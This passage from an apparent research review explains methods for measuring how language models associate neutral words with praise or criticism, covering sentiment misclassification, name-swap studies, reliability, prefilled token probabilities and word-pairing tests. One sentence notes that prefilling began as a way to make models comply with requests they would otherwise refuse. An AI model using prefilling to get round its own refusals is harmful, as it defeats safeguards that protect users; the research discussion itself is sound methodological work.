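The models were much better at recognising positive and negative texts than neutral ones. On a sample of 3,000 tweets, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.78 for positive texts, 0.79 for negative and 0.54 for neutral.

Chen and colleagues tried six prompts, combining two wordings with three orders of the labels, and varied the randomness of the models' answers. The error rates had standard deviations of only 4 to 6 percentage points, so a badly worded prompt is unlikely to explain the results. But the baselines had learned from thousands of examples how annotators used the label "neutral", while the chat models had only the word itself. The gap between them may exist partly because some of the chat models' errors come from a narrower idea of neutrality than the annotators had, rather than from associations with particular words.

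To examine the words themselves, Chen and colleagues used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as work, family and anger. For each category, they sorted the neutral texts by their share of words in that category, divided them into groups and calculated each group's error rate. They then assigned each text its group's error rate and correlated that rate with the text's share of category words.

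Many correlations were strong. The more words about leisure a text contained, the more often Gemma mistook it for positive (0.74), and the more words about work, the more often DeepSeek mistook it for negative (0.77). In both collections, Llama and GPT-4 mistook texts with more family words for positive more often and for negative less often. Most correlations had the same sign in both collections. One exception was that Gemma mistook texts with more religious words for negative less often in GoEmotions but more often in the tweets.

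These correlations make the effect of the words look larger than it is, because averaging within groups hides most of the variation between individual texts. If the error rate rose steadily from 60% among texts with the fewest work words to 70% among those with the most, and the texts were spread evenly across that range, the correlation with the groups' error rates would be close to 1, but the correlation with whether the model misread each text would be only about 0.06. The method also leaves out texts with no words from the category, which would be the most natural comparison.

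Chen and colleagues state that their correlations do not show that the words cause the errors. Texts about work, for example, may contain more complaints that annotators considered too mild to label negative. The study also treats each category separately, although a text can contain words from several.

Other studies confirm that neutral texts are difficult for models to classify, but the models don't always read sentiment into them. In *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B called 70.1% of neutral Turkish texts positive. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) tested GPT, Llama and Gemini models on social media posts about HPV vaccination and heated tobacco. The models were least accurate on neutral posts, but most of their errors were posts that took a side and were classified as neutral. Whether a model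 finds too much or too little sentiment seems to depend on the task as well as on the words.

### Changing one word and keeping the sentence

A researcher can test whether a word causes an error by changing only that word in a text. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) did this with politicians' names in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*. They took 450 sentences from European news articles, 150 each of positive, negative and neutral, and inserted each of 1,319 politicians' names into every sentence. Seven models then classified the sentiment towards the named person in six languages, producing nearly 25 million classifications.

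The researchers had chosen sentences that stayed grammatical and plausible with any of the names, so a reliable classifier should give the same answer every time. They measured departures from this with entropy, which is zero if all the answers are the same and grows as they become more evenly divided. For m sentences, the inconsistency of a model is the average

$$IC = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(Y_i), \qquad H(Y_i) = -\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log_2 p_{ic}$$

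where p is the share of names for which the model chose answer c (positive, negative or neutral) on sentence i. If a model calls a sentence neutral for 90% of the names and positive for 10%, the entropy is 0.47. If it gives each answer for a third of the names, the entropy is 1.58, the maximum. (The base of the logarithm, here 2, only changes the scale.)

All 42 combinations of model and language were inconsistent. The models judged sentences naming left-wing, centre-left or centrist politicians more favourably than sentences naming right-wing or far-right ones. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They were also larger in the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen than in the small versions, even though the larger versions were more accurate.

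Elbouanani and colleagues then replaced each politician with an invented name that suggested the same gender, age and country. The answers became more consistent and slightly more accurate, and most of the political pattern disappeared. This shows that the models were mainly responding to what they had learned about the politicians. Small differences remained, such as higher ratings for women's names and lower ratings for Russian and non-Western names.

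The same design would work for ordinary words. A researcher could write neutral sentences such as "The shop on the corner sells cheese", replace "cheese" with matched control words, and count how often the model classifies each version as negative. Entropy alone would not be enough, because it shows that the answers vary but not which words make them more negative.

### The sentiment of what a model writes

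A word can also influence the text that a model produces. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave language models the start of a sentence, changed one detail and compared the sentiment of the continuations. They used 10 country names, 29 occupations and 34 first names in ten templates for each category, and generated 1,000 continuations from each opening. Their method measures how much one word changes the output, although Garg and colleagues cite the work as the kind of study that overlooks the bias of individual words.

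A sentiment classifier gave each continuation a score S from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). To compare two words, a and b, Huang and colleagues used the Wasserstein-1 distance between their sets of scores:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \left| P(S_a > \tau) - P(S_b > \tau) \right| d\tau$$

For any cut-off τ, the expression inside the bars is the difference between the shares of continuations that score above τ. The integral averages this difference over all cut-offs, so the result does not depend on which cut-off the researcher chooses to separate positive from negative. For "baker" and "accountant", GPT-2 produced a distance of 0.13, with more positive continuations for "baker".

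The classifier could have its own bias against accountants, so Huang and colleagues used three. Two were trained systems. The third, which counted positive and negative opinion words, was less accurate but had no learned associations with occupations. On 100 generated sentences, the classifiers' scores had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.79 with human ratings.

People also rated 50 continuations for "designer" and 50 for "accountant", and the distance between the two sets of ratings was 0.333. This distance is never negative, so chance differences always make it greater than zero. Even if the word had no effect, two samples of 50 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would differ by about 0.06 on average, far less than 0.333. After training designed to reduce the bias, the distance fell to 0.056, about what chance would produce.

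That training also made the continuations less relevant to the occupation in the prompt. A model can reach a distance of zero by ignoring the differences between words, so zero is not always the best result.

### Reliability and validity

These tests measure different things, and a word can lean negative in one and not in another. Researchers can interpret such disagreements using reliability and validity, two concepts from psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement). *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) applies them to language models. A measurement is reliable to the extent that it is free from random error, and valid to the extent that it corresponds to what the researcher wants to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is reliable, but its readings are not valid.

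Researchers can check the reliability of the Sentiment Association Test in three ways. They can split the reviews into random halves, score every word on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. Repeating the test with a reworded template checks what psychologists call parallel-form reliability. Comparing copies of a model trained from different random starting points shows whether a word's lean toward positive or negative reviews comes from the training data and method or appears in only one copy. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that high consistency is not a goal in itself, since a test made of identical questions would be perfectly consistent. Similarly, five nearly identical templates could produce closely matching scores that are all wrong.

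Low reliability also limits how well two tests can agree. In classical test theory, random error weakens the correlation between two tests A and B, so that on average it cannot exceed

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{rel}_A \times \text{rel}_B}$$

where each "rel" is a test's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. If the Sentiment Association Test had a reliability of 0.8 and the Sentiment Shift Test 0.5, the expected correlation would be at most 0.63, even if both measured exactly the same property. Garg and colleagues do not report the reliability of either test, so readers can't tell whether words like "familiar" reveal a real difference or just noise.

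Validity has several parts. Convergent validity means a test agrees with other tests of the same property, which the comparison with the Sentiment Shift Test was meant to show. Predictive validity means the test predicts something else of interest, such as errors on neutral texts. Content validity means the test covers everything it should and nothing else, so a topic confound would be a failure of content validity. Ecological validity means the results carry over to ordinary use.

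*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers and found that many left basic points unclear. For 22% of the tests, the reviewers could not tell how an ideal model would behave. 68% of the tests covered only general-purpose language models and no applications built on them, 42% covered only one model, and 87% covered only English.

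One of their examples is the prompt "People who came from [MASK] are pirates", which other researchers used to test for ethnic bias. A model that gives "Somalia" a higher probability than "Austria" may be biased, or the difference may reflect Austria's lack of a coast. The Sentiment Association Test has a similar problem, since it would count a model as biased for reflecting the slang sense of "cheese".

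Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also found that 26% of the tests used sentiment to measure harm, a practice they question. A stereotype can be positive, such as the belief that a group is good at maths, and many stereotypes about food or dress are neutral. A score near zero for names or group terms therefore does not show that the model treats the groups fairly.

### Do associations predict behaviour?

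Studies of social bias have tested whether scores like this one predict bias in applications, with mixed results. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared the Word Embedding Association Test with bias in applications built on the same word embeddings. It found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and in many cases the correlation was negative or absent.

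The choice of words explains part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with the same words in both measurements. The scores then had moderate to high correlations with bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but little or none with bias in detecting hate speech. Even where the correlation was strong, an embedding with a score of zero still led to biased decisions. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured a model's internal bias on a different set of texts from the one used for the application, a strong correlation disappeared, and the internal score explained only 2.5% of the variation.

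The strongest evidence for a link comes from *Bias after Prompting*, which tested whether four models associated pronouns with stereotypical occupations. It measured this both by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers and by asking multiple-choice questions. Across occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 for every model. But both used the same sentences and the same bias score, so the result is closer to evidence that two versions of one test agree than to a prediction about a new task.

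The pattern of bias persisted in that study, but the size of the bias depended on the sentence. Asking Llama 3 8B the question directly reduced its average bias from 27.7% to 7.3% when the grammar settled whom the pronoun referred to, but barely changed it when the sentence was ambiguous (46.0% and 48.7%). An association may therefore affect a model's answer most when the text doesn't settle it.

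A more recent experiment fits this explanation. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight current models to estimate how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, whose profiles were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with surnames typical of the elite as 62 percentage points more likely to have high status than people with common surnames, but its scores for the applicants differed by only 0.01 points. In five of the eight models, the surname's effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

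Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20, but with so few models this is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The correlation across 80 combinations of surname pair and model was 0.07, which is stronger evidence against a close link. But the surnames hardly affected any of the decisions, so the associations had little variation to predict. The profiles also contained detailed evidence about each applicant, and Abdullah X notes that associations might matter more with other prompts and tasks.

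Nobody appears to have made this comparison for the Sentiment Association Test. A researcher would need the adjusted log ratios of a few hundred neutral words and a set of short neutral texts in which each word can replace another. They would record how much each word changes the model's sentiment rating and correlate those changes with the log ratios. The texts should come from the intended use, such as customer emails or news reports, and include both ambiguous and clearly neutral examples. If the log ratios predict errors only on the ambiguous texts, a user can still use them to identify words to watch for in such texts.

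## Testing current chat models

Unlike RoBERTa, chat models write from left to right, one token (an entry in the model's vocabulary) at a time, so the blank must come last. The researcher records the probability of each target word as the next token after "It was". Chat models are also trained to converse, and many are available only through services that show few or no probabilities.

### From a blank to the next token

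A left-to-right model cannot use the full stop in "It was [MASK]." because it comes after the blank. The model gives much of the probability to words such as "a", "not" and "so", and its probability for "cheese" covers every sentence that begins "It was cheese", including one about cheese sauce. Multiplying by the probability of a full stop restores the original meaning:

$$p(\text{cheese.}) = p(\text{cheese} \mid \text{review, It was}) \times p(\text{.} \mid \text{review, It was cheese})$$

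The second factor requires an extra step for each word after each review.

Words that the tokenizer splits are easier to score in chat models than in RoBERTa. *JET* (2026) calculates the probability of each token in a candidate answer given all the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the exact probability of the whole answer, so "New York" in the earlier example gets 0.5.

A chat model takes a user's message and writes a reply. If the whole prompt is in the user's message, the reply may begin with a stock phrase instead of a target word. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured the probabilities of the first token in replies to school mathematics problems. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, gave its most probable first token an average probability of 99.5% and the twentieth most probable about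 3 in 10 million. The base version, which has not had conversational training, spread its probability more widely.

The usual solution is prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply. For this test, the review goes in the user's message and the reply begins "It was". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) tested prefilling on eight chat models and 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each reply began with a phrase such as "my answer is:", and the most probable option letter counted as the answer. Prefilling raised average accuracy by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points, depending on the model.

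Gemma 2 9B improved the most, with its accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU rising from 33.9% to 72.1%. An instruction in the prompt alone raised it to 70.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on prefilling. Prefilling began as a way to make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, so it can produce a probability for a reply that the model would never have started on its own.

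Even after "It was", neutral words may have extremely small probabilities. The log ratio still works for them, but rounding can distort it. Many open models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a word's score before softmax falls in that range, rounding can erase a small effect of a review. Computing the model's last step with 32-bit numbers reduces this error.

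### Does the probability match the written answer?

A chat model's most probable first token can differ from the answer it goes on to write. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this on six chat models with 414 survey questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. For each reply, they compared the most probable option letter at the start with the option chosen in the full text, which they identified with a classifier trained on hand-labelled replies.

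For the smallest Llama 2 model, the most probable letter and the written reply differed in up to 66.2% of cases. Refusals caused many of these mismatches, since the method still finds a most probable letter when the written reply gives no choice. For the largest Llama 2 model, the mismatch rate was as low as 13.3%. Mismatches also occurred on MMLU, which tests knowledge rather than opinions, at rates from 9.0% for a Mistral model to 51.4% for the smallest Llama 2 model.

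Adding an example to the prompt could make a model's most probable letter a less reliable guide to its written answer. When the example ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly. A prompt for the Sentiment Association Test should therefore not include a sample reply such as "It was great."

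In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token choices when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the question. The exception was a Mistral model whose written answers usually matched its first tokens, and for which the two methods were about equally robust.

These experiments used old models and compared the probabilities of four option letters, not the probability of one word after two kinds of review. They still suggest a simple check. For 200 reviews, the researcher can let the model describe the product or film freely, label each reply favourable or unfavourable, and see whether the label agrees with the word the model finds more probable after the prefilled "It was", "great" or "terrible".

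The researcher cannot use free replies to check "cheese", because they will hardly ever contain the word. Instead, the researcher can add "cheese" after "It was" and let the model finish the sentence several times. If the model usually writes "It was cheese that let the dish down", the probability of "cheese" reflects a comment about an ingredient rather than a description of the whole meal.

### When a service hides the probabilities

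In 2025, *MORABLES*, a test of moral reasoning, reported that OpenAI's service gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o. This feature was not available for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5, or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support the feature. A list of 20 tokens is long enough to include option letters or "great" and "terrible", but is unlikely to include a word such as "cheese".

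The reported probabilities can also change between runs. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT rated the quality of the same article several times. The probabilities of three and four stars were 90% and 10% in one run and 82% and 18% in the next. Researchers using a service like this should repeat each prompt and average the results, which is unnecessary with RoBERTa.

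If the service returns only text, a researcher can ask for many replies and count how often each word appears. For a word with probability p, the standard error of an estimate from n independent replies is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose p is 0.001. After 1,000 replies, the standard error is as large as p, and there is a 37% chance that the word has not appeared. It takes about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the word once, and about 100,000 replies to reduce the standard error to a tenth of p.

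The test also has to compare replies to positive reviews with replies to negative ones. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.001 after positive reviews and 0.0015 after negative ones. To detect this difference at the 5% level four times out of five, the researcher needs about 78,000 replies per group, or 39 for each of 2,000 reviews. With a Bonferroni correction for 400 words, the researcher needs about 220,000 per group. This is expensive but possible, because the researcher can use the same replies for every target word. A word that is 100 times rarer needs about 100 times as many replies.

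A word can be missing from the replies no matter how many are collected, because many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total. A contributor to the forum thread reports that OpenAI fixed this total at 0.98 for some models. At that setting, if words of praise already account for 0.98 of the probability, a word with a probability of 0.001 will never appear.

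Sampling works better for tasks that do not need precise values. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another. It used up to 16 samples per prompt, and its method needs only a rough ranking of probabilities. If the Sentiment Association Test used 16 replies, the smallest estimate above zero would be 6.25%, so nearly all neutral words would score zero.

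### The LLM Word Association Test

The main alternative for closed models uses written answers instead of probabilities. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted the Implicit Association Test into a single prompt. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and asks the model to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The version published in 2025 calls this the LLM Word Association Test.

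Let sₐ and s_b be the two labels, and Xₐ and X_b the sets of words that a stereotype links with them. If N(s, X) is the number of words from X that the model gives label s, the score is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a) + N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a) + N(s_b, X_b)} - 1$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the pairings favour neither direction.

The same method can test a neutral word. Suppose the labels are "cheese" and "bread", and a model pairs them with five negative and five positive words as follows.

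| Label | Negative words | Positive words |
|---|---|---|
| cheese | 4 | 2 |
| bread | 1 | 3 |

Four of the six words paired with "cheese" are negative, and three of the four paired with "bread" are positive. The score is 4/6 + 3/4 − 1 = 0.42, a moderate link between "cheese" and criticism.

A worked example by Bai and colleagues seems to divide by the number of words in each category instead. That gives 4/5 + 3/5 − 1 = 0.40 here, so the choice of denominator makes little difference. It matters more when a model uses one label for nearly everything. If the model writes "cheese" after every word except one positive word, the formula gives 0.56 and the other method gives 0.20. If it writes "cheese" after all ten words, the formula divides by zero. Studies should therefore state which denominator they use and how often the model chose each label.

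Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models with 21 stereotypes. On an existing test of ambiguous questions, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. In one run of the pairing test, it labelled all eight positive words "white" and all eight negative words "black". As colour words, "white" and "black" also have meanings unrelated to race, so this example may overstate the racial association.

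The pairing scores also predicted GPT-4's decisions in tasks such as assigning jobs to two candidates. A one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.7. But GPT-4 wrote the pairings and then made the decisions in response to the same prompt, so the pairings may have influenced the decisions.

### What forced pairing measures

A pairing score measures which of two labels a model links more readily with good or bad words. A score of 0.42 for "cheese" and "bread" could mean the model links "cheese" with criticism, "bread" with praise, or both. Replacing "bread" with several other neutral words would help show which. The Sentiment Association Test scores "cheese" on its own, although it also needs control words to remove any shift that the words share.

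As with other forced choices, even a slight preference can produce a score of 1, whereas probabilities after reviews can show that the preference is slight. A model also writes all the pairings in one reply, so an early choice can influence later ones, which makes 16 pairings weaker evidence than 16 separate answers.

Forced pairing uses no reviews, so differences in review topics cannot affect the score. It also works for nouns as well as adjectives, because the label does not have to complete a sentence. It measures a direct link between a word and words of praise or criticism, while the review-based test measures whether the word becomes a more likely description after praise or criticism. The two tests could therefore disagree about a word such as "familiar".

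A model that ignores the instructions and picks labels at random will average about zero, just as an unbiased model would. This may partly explain why larger models often score higher. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), a medical study with 12,000 runs, reports a mean of 0.47 for a DeepSeek chat model and 0.22 for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Across all models, the mean was 0.38 and the standard deviation 0.71, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's bias. Testing pairs of words with obvious answers, such as "flower" and "poison", would show whether a model can do the task.

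Free association avoids the forced choice. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) collect the words a model gives in response to a cue and connect them in a network. They then simulate how activation spreads from one word to others. People can do the same association task, so the method allows a direct comparison between models and people. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing their scores with human results, since the human test relies on reaction times.

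### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this changes pairing scores. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times per model, with and without reasoning.

| Model family | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
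|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning has an effect, because the researchers switched it on and off in the same model, Claude Opus 4.1. For GPT they compared two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they asked it to think step by step. The small changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant.

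A second experiment, closer to the Sentiment Association Test, used neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, a property called semantic prosody. For example, "cause" often comes before words such as "damage", and "restore" before words such as "peace". *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2022) had found that people rate such words as neutral but still associate them with positive or negative things in indirect tests.

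Apsel and Jones used "provide", "gain", "guarantee" and "restore" as the positive set, and "cause", "commit", "peddle" and "ease" as the negative set. Without reasoning, the models paired these words with positive and negative terms in the expected direction more often than chance. Reasoning made no significant difference in any model family. The researchers suggest that reasoning reduces only the associations models are trained to avoid, such as social stereotypes.

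The test used only eight words, so the evidence is limited. The researchers also asked the models to rate the words directly and reported no significant difference between the two sets. For Claude they give p = 0.069, but the reported t-value of 2.782 with six degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. Claude may therefore have rated the two sets differently even when asked directly.

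Reasoning complicates the review-based test because the probability of "cheese" depends on the reasoning the model has just written. A researcher can generate several chains of reasoning for each review, record the word's probability after each, and average the results. For ordinary neutral words, switching reasoning off is simpler.

### Pairing words with "transgender" and "cisgender"

In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) used the pairing test to measure sentiment towards transgender people. They worked with transgender people to list common prejudices, then used the list to choose 15 positive and 15 negative words in each of eight categories, such as morality, appearance and risk. In each of 50 runs per category, seven models labelled five positive and five negative words as "transgender" or "cisgender" (having a gender identity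 that matches one's sex assigned at birth).

In most categories, in both English and Spanish, the models paired negative words more often with "transgender" and positive words more often with "cisgender". The pattern was especially consistent for appearance, risk and veracity. The models showed no such bias when the researchers asked them directly. Language may matter more for other subjects. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025) ran the pairing test on GPT-4 in five languages and reported large differences between the languages.

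The labels may be a problem because people usually leave "cisgender" unstated. Adding labels such as "woman" and "trans woman" would show whether the result depends on the unusual term.

Hirsch and colleagues also had the models assign a medical appointment to one of two patients. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, but both OpenAI models and both Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV testing and mental health care. Asking for an explanation often reduced the preference in gynaecology but had little effect on preferences for the other appointments. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced the preferences without removing them. A single sentiment score could not have predicted this pattern, because which group the models favoured depended on the kind of appointment.

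### What conversational training changes

Some chat models give milder ratings on political subjects than others. In *BIPOLAR*, Filip, Pavlíček and Sosík (2025) wrote matching positive and negative statements about Russia and Ukraine and asked five models to rate their sentiment from 0 to 100. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.0 gave positive and negative statements more similar scores than Mistral did. On average, all five models rated statements about Ukraine more favourably than statements about Russia, and Llama 3 showed the smallest difference.

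The Llama and Mistral models had also had conversational training, so this does not show that such training dampens sentiment. The proprietary models also differ from them in size and training data. But if a model responds weakly to political praise and criticism, every word's score will be smaller with political reference texts. Comparing each target with mildly positive and mildly negative words would show whether its lean is small or all scores have shrunk.

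In a controlled experiment, *Aligning to What?* compared the same models before and after training on human preferences, using three training methods on Llama 3 8B and one of those methods on Mistral. The paper measured the results with matched guise probing and concluded that the training did not meaningfully change the models' covert bias against speakers of African American English.

In one Llama 3 experiment, the scores of the character traits rose by 0.175 on average with paired tweets, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Nearly all traits rose by similar amounts, so the training changed the overall level of the scores much more than the differences between traits. With unrelated tweets, the average change was close to zero (−0.026), but the standard deviation was 0.201, so some traits changed substantially. When the model first learned to follow instructions from example replies,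 the average change and the variation between traits were both small.

A chat model's direct ratings can also be too extreme. In *Limitations in cultural context*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from native speakers, Chinese models and international models for 200 Chinese words and 225 sentences. The models' ratings largely matched people's on whether a text was positive or negative, and did better than a traditional sentiment lexicon. But the models generally exaggerated the intensity of the sentiment, especially for words about sensory perception and for ironic sentences.

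The direction of a chat model's rating is therefore more reliable than the rating's strength. This matters when choosing neutral words, because a model whose ratings are too extreme could rate a slightly negative word as clearly negative. It also makes human labels more important for ironic reviews.

### A design for an open-weight chat model

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the review-based test on a chat model. Gemma 4 31B would be a good choice because Google has released both the base and the chat version. Qwen3.6-27B, from another developer, could show whether the results are specific to Gemma. The following design would answer most of the questions above:

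1. Choose 40 neutral adjectives as targets and four controls for each, following the procedure for building a word list. Add 40 words with known polarity, half mild and half strong. Test nouns such as "cheese" separately, with "It reminded me of".
2. Use the 2,440 pairs of edited film reviews by Kaushik and colleagues, and add 300 newly written pairs that Gemma cannot have memorised.
3. Use the five adjective templates recommended earlier, without the blank and the full stop. Switch reasoning off.
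4. Run each review and template in the three conditions below. The 5,480 reviews, five templates and three conditions require 82,200 passes.
5. Record the log probability of every word, computed with 32-bit numbers. On a random sample of 200 reviews, also multiply by the probability of a full stop and check whether the ranking of the words changes.
6. For each pair, take the difference in log probability and subtract the controls' median. Average over pairs and templates, then run the permutation test for paired reviews.

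| Version | Where the review and "It was" go |
|---|---|
| Base | One continuous text |
| Chat | The same continuous text |
| Chat | Review in the user's message, "It was" at the start of the reply |

Researchers can measure the effect of the later training by comparing the base and chat versions on the same continuous text. They can then measure the effect of the conversation format by comparing the chat version's results in the two formats. They need to test the chat version on continuous text to separate these effects.

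Before looking at the targets, the researcher should check that the strong and mild words score in the expected directions in all three conditions, and that the prefilled verdicts match freely written ones.

Finally, the researcher should run the LLM Word Association Test on the chat version with the same targets, pairing each with several controls. If the pairing scores rank the words in much the same order as the log ratios, the pairing test could be used as a substitute on closed models. If not, a pairing score from a closed model would be weak evidence of how a review changes the probability of a word.
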